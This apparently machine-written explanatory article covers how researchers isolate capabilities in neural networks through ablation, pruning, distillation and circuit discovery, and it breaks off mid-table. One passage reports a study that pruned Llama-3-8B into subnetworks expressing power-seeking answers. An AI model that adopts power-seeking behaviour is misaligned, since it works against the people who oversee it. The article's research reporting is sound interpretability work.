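# Minimal functional modules in large neural networks: isolating a capability by pruning and distillation

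## Networks, ablation, pruning and distillation in brief

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training on text. It can translate, write code, add figures and answer questions about chemistry. A minimal functional module is a much smaller unit that has one of these abilities and little else. Researchers mainly try to obtain such modules by pruning, which removes the parts of the large network that the ability does not need, or by distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the large one. It is harder to establish whether the result works the way the large network did than whether it gives the same answers.

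The most common motive is to save memory and computation. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 takes 130.4 gigabytes of memory to load, although many users want it for only one task. A smaller network is also easier to study because it has fewer parts to explain. And a model that contains only what its task requires might lack abilities its owner doesn't want it to have; García-Carrasco and colleagues mention this briefly, in reference to security vulnerabilities in components that the task never uses. These motives require different standards of proof. Someone who wants to save computation only needs a small network that gets the right answers. Right answers alone don't show how the large network gets them, which matters to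 someone studying it, and someone who wants an ability removed needs evidence about what the small network cannot do.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model's adjustable numbers are called weights. Many experiments in this field use GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

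Each layer has two kinds of component. One is the MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which consists of neurons and works on one token position at a time. As *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) describes it, a neuron multiplies each entry of the incoming vector by an input weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed curve that turns strongly negative totals into almost zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. The neuron then contributes a fixed vector, its output weights, scaled by that activation. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, each with 768 input and 768 output weights.

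Attention heads move information between tokens, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as their basic function. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, and brings a transformed part of their vectors to the current position.

Neither kind of component overwrites the vector that it receives. It adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is simply the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. This is what makes it possible to treat the network as a graph. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, work through a transformer with one layer, two heads h₁ and h₂, and one MLP layer m. If x₀ is the vector that enters, the vector that leaves is

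x₁ = x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀) + m(x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀)).

Every term inside a bracket is an input to the component outside it. So the components are the nodes of the graph, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the output of the first is part of the input of the second. Removing the node m deletes the last term altogether. Removing only the edge from h₁ to m changes that term to m(x₀ + h₂(x₀)), while h₁(x₀) still reaches the output by its own direct edge. (The bookkeeping leaves out a rescaling step that real transformers apply to the stream before each component.)

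Because the stream carries everything forward, a component has edges to components many layers later, and the number of edges grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, which gives 11,611 edges when counted as above, with one input node and one output node. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 because they treat a head's three inputs as separate destinations. Two of these inputs determine which tokens the head draws information from, and the third determines what information it takes. Researchers can also divide the network into neurons, which are far more numerous. The five models of two to four billion parameters that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.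 "One percent of the components" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which components were counted, and it may not be one percent of the weights, because components differ in size. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has about 4.7 million weights, as many as 24 heads at about 197,000 each.

Superposition complicates all attempts to divide a network in this way. A layer in superposition stores more features (properties of the input, such as being in French) than it has dimensions, so some of the directions that represent features must overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout of one feature also picks up any overlapping feature that is active on the same input (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

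### A standard task, and two ways to score it

A large share of the experiments use one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, with unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They chose the task because it occurs in ordinary language but can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains.

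GPT-2 small does this well, though how well depends on the measure. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The average probability of the right name was only 49 percent, because the model also assigns probability to other continuations. Many later papers count an answer as correct whenever the right name beats the wrong one. By that measure, random guessing between the two names scores 50 percent, and a module could score 100 percent while assigning most of its probability to words that make no sense.

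Training needs a finer score than right or wrong. The usual score is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 49 percent gives a loss of 0.71 and a probability of 1 percent gives a loss of 4.6, so confident errors increase the loss sharply.

The loss compares a model with the text. To compare a module with the parent model, the large network from which it came, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(t) is the probability that the parent gives to token t, and Q(t) the probability that the module gives to it, then

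KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose only two names are possible, and the parent splits its probability 90 to 10 where the module splits it 60 to 40. The divergence is then 0.23. Both networks choose the same name, so accuracy shows no difference at all. The divergence is a distance only in a loose sense, since swapping the two networks in this example gives 0.31. It also rewards agreement and nothing else: a module that corrects the parent's mistakes has a worse KL score than one that repeats them. That is the right behaviour for a measure of copying, and the wrong one for anybody who only wants a good small model.

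### Ablation

In ablation, researchers disable a component and observe how the output changes to find out whether the component matters. Later components still need a vector in place of the disabled component's output, and no value is neutral, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement. The three usual choices are a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output over some set of inputs (mean ablation), and its output on a different, randomly chosen input (resampling).

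A made-up example shows how much the replacement value matters. Suppose that in the IOI task an early head adds a single number to the stream, 7 when the answer is Mary and 5 when it is John, and that the two answers are equally common. A later layer subtracts 6, then raises the logit of "Mary" by the result if it is positive, or the logit of "John" by its absolute value if it is negative. Zero ablation passes −6 to the logits, so the network favors John in every sentence, by six times the usual margin. Mean ablation puts in a 6, so the result is 0 and neither name is favored. Resampling puts in a 7 or a 5 from another sentence, so the network favors one name by the usual margin, but it is the wrong name half the time. All three methods remove the same information about the sentence, but they do different damage because they put in different values.

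Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input, and spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value passing misleading information to downstream components. To separate the two, they searched for the constant that does the least harm when it replaces a component's output. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, for the median head or MLP layer, this best constant raised the loss (measured against the full model's own predictions) by only 11.1 percent as much as zeros did, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as the mean. So for a typical component, most of the harm in an ordinary ablation was spoofing. A large drop in performance after zero ablation is therefore weak evidence on its own that the component contributed to the task.

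The set of inputs used to compute the replacement also matters. For mean ablation, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same template as the IOI sentences but with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar and removed the repetition. Averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, because every IOI sentence repeats one. Resampling can use matched sentences in a similar way, as Conmy and colleagues did in their search for circuits, the subgraphs that cause a given behaviour. They preferred resampling because more projects had already used it. The argument for it, which they credit to earlier work by Chan and colleagues, is that zeros and averages push the network too far from any state it could really be in, as the 6 does in the example above.

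Still, no replacement value is best in every case. Conmy and colleagues also tested their search algorithm on two tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. The algorithm did poorly when it replaced activations with values from other inputs, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. The replacement value is also only one of the decisions involved in ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, at which token positions, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

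That last decision can completely change the result. Oskin trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, picked out the components that contributed most to each prediction, and ran the test in both directions.

| Replacement value | Prediction changes when the chosen components are ablated | Prediction survives when everything else is ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
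| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

When Oskin disabled the chosen components, it hardly mattered what he replaced their outputs with. When he kept only those components, replacing the other outputs with zeros gave a success rate at least six times that of the alternatives. He attributes this to the many components whose output lowers the predicted token's score. Zeroing removes their effect along with everything else, so the right token can score higher than in the intact model.

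Replacing the removed components with zeros made the chosen ones look better in that experiment, but it can also have the opposite effect. García-Carrasco and colleagues removed components from GPT-2 small one after another and had to keep more of them when using zeros than when using means, probably because the missing averages disrupted later components. The two experiments differ in both the task and how they chose the components, and together they rule out any simple ranking of the methods from lenient to strict. A claim that a few components suffice for a task is hard to interpret without the replacement value.

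### Pruning

An ablated component stays in the network, so the computer still stores it and usually still runs it. Pruning removes it permanently. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that two kinds of ablation have a direct counterpart in pruning. Zero ablation of a head amounts to deleting it, and mean ablation amounts to replacing it with one fixed vector that the network adds to the stream. Resampling has no such counterpart because its replacement value changes from run to run.

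*Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides pruning methods into two families. Sparse pruning sets individual weights to zero but keeps the network's shape. Structured pruning removes whole layers, heads or channels (single dimensions of the vectors or of the MLP layers), leaving an ordinary, smaller network. The pruning ratio is the fraction of weights removed, and the granularity is the smallest unit the method can choose to keep or remove. At the same ratio, finer granularity preserves more of the parent's performance but saves less time and memory, because common hardware gains little from scattered zeros. Most methods rank the units by estimated importance and remove the lowest. Many then train the remaining network further to recover lost performance. This recovery training is useful in engineering but makes it harder to study the parent, since weights that changed after pruning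 may hold something the parent never had.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the large one, the teacher, without needing to cut anything from the teacher. In ordinary training, the student's target is only the token that came next in the text. In distillation, the target includes the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, typically by lowering the KL divergence between the two. The student can have a different number of layers or a different width, and if it starts from random weights, none of its components corresponds to any particular component of the teacher.

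Developers often combine pruning and distillation. The AI company Mistral did so for the models in *Ministral 3* (2026). It pruned a parent of 24 billion parameters to 14 billion and trained the result on the parent's outputs, then repeated the cycle to reach 8 billion and 3 billion. The training used between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, while the comparable Qwen3 and Llama 3 models used 36 and 15 trillion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination across many subjects, the smallest model scored 70.7 percent against the parent's 81.0. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 60.1 against the parent's 55.8, so its mathematical ability cannot be simply a reduced copy of the parent's. Mistral did not try to confine any of these general-purpose models to a single ability.

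## What counts as a capability, a module and the smallest one

Before anyone can cut a single ability out of a model, someone has to define the ability precisely enough for a program to test it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities from one model to another, gives a definition that fits most experiments in this field. A capability is a measurable behaviour, and a model M has it if

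E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ,

where m is the measure of performance, E is the average over questions q and prompts p from stated distributions, and τ is the level that performance has to reach. The definition also requires the result to survive small rewordings. "GPT-2 small can do IOI" is therefore shorthand for a longer claim: on a stated set of sentences, the model prefers the right name to the wrong one at least, say, 99 percent of the time.

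The inputs, the measure and the required level all affect which components a module needs. A made-up network has four components, A, B, C and D, which add 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 and −0.7 to the score of the correct answer. The network answers correctly if the total is at least 1.0, and removing a component sets its contribution to zero. The full network scores 1.5. C alone scores 1.0, so the smallest module has one component.

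If the required level rises to 1.1, C no longer suffices, and the smallest modules are any two of A, B and C. If the module must instead score within 0.2 of the full network, as a measure of copying might require, A and B together score too low at 1.2, but C with either A or B passes at 1.6. Now suppose the original measure and the level of 1.0 still apply, but there is a second kind of input, on which C and D contribute nothing. The full network still gets these inputs right, with a score of 1.2, but only because of A and B, so {A, B} becomes the smallest module that handles both kinds.

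Real networks are just as sensitive to the choice of inputs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Circuits* that existing search methods can return a very different circuit when a researcher adds, removes or swaps a few equivalent examples. To address this, they rerun the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that the runs consistently select. On language tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, these circuits had up to 80 percent fewer edges than ordinary ones, with the same or better accuracy. In the extreme cases, most of the ordinary circuit was therefore unnecessary for the task and was probably selected because of the particular examples used.

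Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, widened the set of inputs instead. In small image classifiers, they first looked for circuits that matched the full network on a sample of images, within a set tolerance. They then looked for circuits that provably matched it on every image in a small neighborhood around each sampled image. For a network that reads handwritten digits, circuits averaged 12.6 neurons in the first search and 15.8 in the second. Only 19 percent of the circuits from the first search matched the network throughout the neighborhood.

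### Five meanings of "module"

Researchers call at least five different things modules, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A circuit is a subgraph of the parent model that produces the behaviour while the rest of the network stays in place with fixed outputs. Hadad and colleagues write its output as f_C(x | C̄ = α), where the circuit C processes the input x and everything outside it, C̄, holds the background values α. These values often come from real inputs, so they can supply information that the circuit needs but doesn't compute, such as the grammar of the sentence. Chen and colleagues note that circuits typically fail in isolation, when zeros replace the background values.

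A sheaf has to pass that harder test. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, extracted sheaves with a search that learns which edges and weights to keep. Across a range of language and reasoning tasks, the sheaves preserved 93 to 100 percent of the model's performance with 1 to 7 percent of its weights and connections. A sheaf is the closest thing to a part that someone could remove and run on its own. It can still misrepresent how the parent network works, because the parent's other components are not zero in normal operation. In the four-component example, C alone qualifies as a sheaf, but in the intact network C succeeds only because A and B compensate for D.

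A module can also be a cluster, a group of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the outside. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat the network as a graph in which each edge has the absolute value of the weight between two neurons. They divide the neurons into groups X₁ to X_k and compute

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ).

Here W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total edge weight between a group and the rest of the network, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total edge weight at the group's neurons, counting internal edges twice. Dividing the n-cut by k gives roughly the share of a group's edge weight that crosses its boundary, so a low value means the groups are well separated. Uneven weights create some clustering by chance, so Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

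Many trained networks clustered better than their shuffled copies. In one set of runs with ten groups, ten digit classifiers were pruned and trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training. All ten clustered better than all 320 of their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 6.69, against 7.42 for the shuffles, so on average about 67 percent of a group's edge weight crossed its boundary, compared with 74 percent in the shuffles. The difference is statistically clear, but the groups are far from separate. The experiments covered only image classifiers.

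Since the n-cut depends only on the weights, it can't show whether a cluster has a specific function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested this by disabling each cluster and comparing the damage with that from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. The clusters ranked among the most damaging groups more often than chance would predict, but they weren't always more damaging on average.

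Sorting neurons into groups can also miss a separation that exists. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 small tasks. Two of the tasks shared no computation. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. For this pair, they looked for two parts of the network's internal state where removing either part harmed one task and spared the other. In networks with a common activation curve, tanh, the separation score was 0.00 when each part had to be a set of neurons. It rose to 0.37 when the parts could be any perpendicular sets of directions in the space of activations, and to 0.47 when the directions didn't have to be perpendicular. In networks with a different curve, softplus, sets of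 neurons already scored 0.59. A finding that a network has no modules therefore applies only to the kinds of parts the researcher tested.

Some researchers divide the weights instead of the neurons. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices and treat each term as a candidate module. A term can involve many neurons, each of which can also take part in other terms.

Finally, a module can be a small model trained to reproduce the behaviour, such as a student from distillation. It can replace the parent on the task, but the two need not have anything else in common.

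### Retraining and what it implies

If a subnetwork does the task with the parent's weights unchanged, those weights were enough for the task. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, met this standard in small networks that had learned several tasks. They extracted compact subnetworks and, without retraining, recombined them through alternative pathways to reconstruct a computation that the full network had learned.

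If a pruned network performs a task only after brief recovery training, that is weaker evidence that it inherited the ability than if it had needed no retraining. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt or a small change to the activations can bring out, from absent ones, which a model has to acquire by training. Recovery training might reconnect an ability that survived the pruning, or teach it again. One control is to give the same amount of training to a network of the same shape with random weights. If that network learns the task equally well, the pruned network's success is poor evidence that it inherited anything.

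After full retraining, we can infer almost nothing about which of the parent's components produced the capability. Retraining can even produce an ability the parent lacked, as when Mistral's smallest model beat its parent at competition mathematics.

### Minimal and minimum

A module is minimal if removing any part of it makes the capability fail. It is a minimum module if no smaller set of components has the capability. The difference matters because most search methods are designed to find, at best, a minimal module.

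In the four-component example, the full network scores 1.5. Removing either A or B lowers the score to 0.9, and removing C lowers it to 0.5, so each of the three is necessary in the full network. Removing D raises the score to 2.2, and after that none of the three is necessary. Testing the components one at a time in the full network would therefore wrongly suggest that the module must contain all three. {A, B} is minimal because it scores 1.2 while A or B alone scores only 0.6, but it isn't a minimum because C alone is enough.

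Many searches are greedy. They test components one at a time and remove each one that the module can do without at that point, so the final module depends on the order of testing.

| Order of trial | What happens | What remains after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A, B and C stay because D is still there; then D goes | A, B, C |
| D, C, A, B | D and C go; A and B now need each other | A, B |
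| D, A, B, C | D, A and B go | C |

The set in the top row isn't even minimal. A second pass would shrink it to {A, B} if the search tried removing C first, and to {C} otherwise.

D causes the problem in the top row by lowering the score. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding components to a set that passes never makes it fail. This test isn't monotonic, because adding D to C lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.3. They proved that when the test is monotonic, a single greedy pass always ends at a minimal set. That set may not be a minimum, though. Even without D in the network, a search that tried removing C first would stop at {A, B}. Real networks also have components like D, such as those Oskin blamed for his odd results with zero ablation.

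"Nothing more can come out" is also ambiguous, because components that can't be removed one at a time may be removable together. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a small logic circuit that combines its components by exclusive-or, an operation in which two equal inputs cancel. The three components carry x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the correct output is x₂. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ does no harm. A search that tests only single removals would therefore keep all three. A module is minimal in the full sense only if removing any component or group of components breaks it.

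### How hard it is to find the minimum

The heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small have about 10⁴⁷ possible subsets, too many to test individually. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether an algorithm could avoid exhaustive search in multi-layer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers.

Deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that matches its output on one given input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. If the circuit has to match the full network on every possible input, the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which is probably harder still, because even checking one candidate means accounting for all the inputs.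 Counting the circuits that work is also hard (#P-hard). Settling for nearly the smallest circuit does not generally make the problem easy, since Adolfi and colleagues also proved that many versions of it are hard to approximate efficiently.

An algorithm can efficiently find a quasi-minimal circuit, one that works and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. This is a weak guarantee, since even the full four-component network meets it, because removing A breaks the network. The search is fast because the algorithm fixes an order of removal and repeatedly halves the interval between a point where the circuit still works and a point where it has failed, until the two are one component apart. For the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, that takes about 15 tests, compared with 32,000 for one greedy pass. Repeating greedy passes until no single edge can be removed could take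 on the order of a billion tests, by Hadad and colleagues' general bound.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier. Hadad and colleagues found a way to prove that some circuits are the smallest possible, provided the test is monotonic. They look for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Any working circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set, so the size of the smallest collection that does so is a lower limit on the circuit's size. In the example without D, {A, C} and {B, C} are both blocking sets, and C belongs to both, so the limit is one component. In some runs on small image classifiers, a greedy search found circuits as small as this limit, which proves that no smaller circuit works. For large language models, "the smallest circuit" nearly always means the smallest one the search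 found.

### What to count

The smallest module by one count may not be the smallest by another. One of Chen and colleagues' sheaves for the IOI task has 1,158 edges, 3.56 percent of the total. But the weights in this kind of graph belong to the heads and MLP layers that the edges connect, so a sheaf with very few edges could still need most of the parent's weights. Counting heads or neurons is a better way to measure how many parts there are to explain, and counting nonzero weights is a better way to measure storage. Since one weight may take up 64 bits and another 8, a count in bits measures storage more completely than a count of weights.

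### The smallest network of any origin

One can also look for the smallest network that has the capability, wherever its weights come from, rather than the smallest part of a given parent. AdderBoard, a public contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains, is a search for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. An entry must answer at least 99 percent of 10,000 random test problems correctly and write out the sum one token at a time. The code that runs it must be generic, so that the network does the adding and not the program around it.

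The contest grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos gave two coding agents the same prompt. Claude Code produced an adder with 6,080 parameters that scored 100 percent, and Codex produced one with 1,644 that scored 99.04 percent. If the pass mark had been 99.5 percent, the smaller adder would have failed and the starting record would have been nearly four times as high.

Contestants have since built much smaller adders. The smallest trained one on the leaderboard has 62 parameters, and Zarechnev (2026), in *57 Parameters Is All You Need*, describes one with 57. When people set the weights by hand, 10 parameters are enough. The hand-built network proves that a transformer of that size can represent addition, and the trained ones show what a learning algorithm can find, but none of them shows how a large language model adds.

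These records also depend on the counting rules. AdderBoard counts a parameter once however often the network reuses it, and leaves out fixed encodings of token position. Two of the hand-coded entries rely on 64-bit numbers, which these rules count the same as less precise ones. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets stricter rules for a similar contest, which also count frozen parameters and most stored constants, so the same network could have a different official size in each contest.

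If size is counted the same way for both, the smallest network that performs a task, however it was made, can't be larger than the smallest part of a parent network that performs the task alone, because that part is itself a network. It can be far smaller, since the parent may perform the task in a roundabout way that leaves no compact part to extract. One AdderBoard contestant started from a parent, a 311-parameter adder, and compressed its weight matrices to reach 275 parameters with 99.98 percent accuracy. That was a 12 percent reduction, while contestants who changed the design got down to 62 parameters.

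## Whether capabilities sit in identifiable parts of a network

Researchers make two claims about where capabilities sit in a network. The strong claim is that each capability has its own small set of components, which do little else. The weak claim is that some components matter more to a capability than others. Pruning can succeed even if only the weak claim is true, since a few components may be enough for a task while also serving many other tasks. Removing one capability while leaving the rest intact requires something close to the strong claim to be true.

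The weak claim is fairly easy to support, since it requires only that ablating the components that score highest for a task do more damage than ablating a random set of the same size. The strong claim also requires that the same components matter across examples of the task, that ablating them not harm performance on other tasks, and that the sets for different tasks barely overlap.

### Double dissociation

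Neuropsychologists studying brain injuries were the first to face the problem of inferring from damage whether a capability has its own region. An injury might leave a patient unable to form sentences but still able to do arithmetic. Language may have its own region, or it may simply be the harder task, which any damage impairs first. A second patient who can form sentences but can't do arithmetic rules out the simple version of the difficulty explanation, because neither task can be the harder one for both patients. Together, the two cases are called a double dissociation. Researchers can test for one in a neural network by ablating each task's components separately and measuring performance on both tasks each time.

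Even a perfect double dissociation doesn't establish the strong claim. Consider a hypothetical network that passes a task when its score reaches 7.5. Component 1 adds 3 to the score on task A and 2 to the score on task B. Component 2 adds 2 and 3, and the rest of the network adds 5 to each. Without component 1, A scores 7 and fails while B scores 8 and passes. Without component 2, A passes and B fails. Yet both components contribute to both tasks, and half of the intact network's score on each task comes from the rest of the network, which isn't specialized. The pass mark makes a difference in how much each component contributes look like complete specialization, so the size of each drop is more informative than which task failed.

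The results also depend on how the components are chosen. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons selective for English or Chinese in 17 models, ranking them by activation multiplied by gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the neuron). Ablating the Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English-selective ones had no clearly selective effect in 12. This asymmetry reversed under a different measure of importance.

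### Masks, grafts and language units

Some of the earlier searches for modules worked on individual weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber froze a network's weights and trained a mask that turns each weight on or off, aiming to perform one function well with as few weights as possible. The overlap between the masks for two functions indicates how much the functions share. But choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training, so a mask that works may pick out weights that the original network used for something else.

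Panigrahi and colleagues took a different approach, which they called grafting, in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023). They started from a pre-trained model with weights θ_pre and a version with weights θ_ft, which had received further training on one task. A mask γ then selects the weights to copy from the second model into the first:

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre,

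where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The skill counts as localized if γ selects very few weights and the grafted model does about as well on the task as the fine-tuned one. This locates what fine-tuning changed, which is not necessarily where the capability sits. A few altered weights might only switch on an ability that the pre-trained model already had, spread over many others.

As Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) describe in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method borrowed from brain imaging to select the neurons whose activations differed most between real sentences and lists of non-words. These neurons predicted brain recordings better than random ones did, and setting them to zero harmed the model, so AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that they formed a language network. Hanna and colleagues object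 that a few neurons in most language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for large differences tends to find these neurons whatever inputs are compared, and disturbing them severely harms the model's performance in general, so the damage could have little to do with language.

### Personality subnetworks

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, applied pruning to behaviours such as power-seeking and to the four-letter Myers–Briggs personality types. They ran text typical of a personality through the model and scored each weight by its absolute value times the average absolute activation of its input. For each output of a layer, they kept the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero, without retraining. For opposite traits, a variant favours weights whose inputs differ most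 between the two.

On a test of power-seeking answers, the best masked version of Llama-3-8B matched the target behaviour 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent for the full model when prompted to adopt the behaviour and 69.5 percent after fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues also checked whether pruning particular weights caused the change. The unmasked model tested as personality type ENFJ and a masked version as INFP, with a score of 15 to 4 for "perceiving" over "judging". Restoring a single MLP weight matrix in an early layer moved the score back towards judging, at 6 to 13, while restoring an attention matrix gave 17 to 2.

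So specific weights do affect the expressed personality, but the subnetworks are far from separate modules. In Llama-2-13B, the masks for opposite traits differed in only 0.75 to 1.34 percent of their entries. The best success rate for changing the model's personality type, 75 percent, came from masks that removed 60 percent of the weights, which still leaves a large network. Some changes failed, including one between INFJ and INFP, where the two masked models had almost identical activations near the output (a cosine similarity of 0.988, where 1 means the same direction). Evidently, opposite traits share most of the weights their masks keep, and a small remainder shifts the behaviour towards one trait or the other.

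### Forty-six tasks in six large models

The strongest evidence for localization comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every MLP neuron they computed

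score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered problem) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to that neuron. This method, attribution patching, approximates the effect of swapping in the neuron's activation from the altered problem, and it scores all neurons at once. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 percent for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

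They then ablated the neurons chosen for one task while the model worked on a different one, replacing the neurons' activations with those from the altered version of the problem. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain | Its tasks, when ablating neurons of another task in the domain | Other domains' tasks, when ablating its neurons | Its tasks, when ablating other domains' neurons |
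|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

This is a double dissociation between each domain and the rest, although the differences for social reasoning were not statistically significant. Consistent with this, ablating language neurons produced grammatical mistakes but left the reasoning largely intact, while ablating physical-reasoning neurons produced wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Shared vocabulary within a domain probably doesn't explain the result, because in GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from the rest but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other.

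However, these neurons are only part of what each domain uses. The replacement values came from a problem with a different answer, so part of the damage came from misleading the model rather than from removing information. When Han and colleagues repeated the test on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 when they used mean values instead, and to 6.2 when they used zeros. The model therefore kept most of its formal reasoning without the neurons that another formal task relied on most.

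Ablating more neurons does more damage, but it is less selective. In the same model, as the share of ablated neurons rose from 0.05 to 5 percent, the average loss grew from 15.0 to 43.0 points within a domain and from 1.2 to 16.6 points in other domains. Two tasks in the same domain shared only 12.9 percent of their combined neurons, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0 percent. If the sets are of equal size, roughly 23 percent of a task's neurons also belong to the set for another task in its domain. The experiment gives good evidence that domains favor different neurons, but much less evidence that each task has its own compact unit.

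### Consistent or specific, but not both

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits recur across examples and whether they are specific to one task. They used five models and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and the easy and hard parts of the ARC science exam. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the components and kept the top 10 percent. A task's circuit was every component that appeared in at least half of these per-example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons. They used two ranking methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which refine attribution patching by changing its gradient calculation.

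Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6 percent of each example's circuit under EAP-IG and 78.4 percent under RelP. For circuits made of neurons, the medians were 3.9 percent under EAP-IG and 4.5 percent under RelP.

The ablation results supported the opposite conclusion. Li and Subramani compared ablating a task's circuit with ablating a random set of the same size and mix of component types. They measured necessity as the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy. They also measured a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit minus the average it loses when they ablate each of the other five tasks' circuits. They ran every comparison with both zero ablation and mean ablation.

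| Components and ranking method | Necessity (zeros) | Necessity (means) | Specificity gap in points (zeros) | Specificity gap in points (means) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
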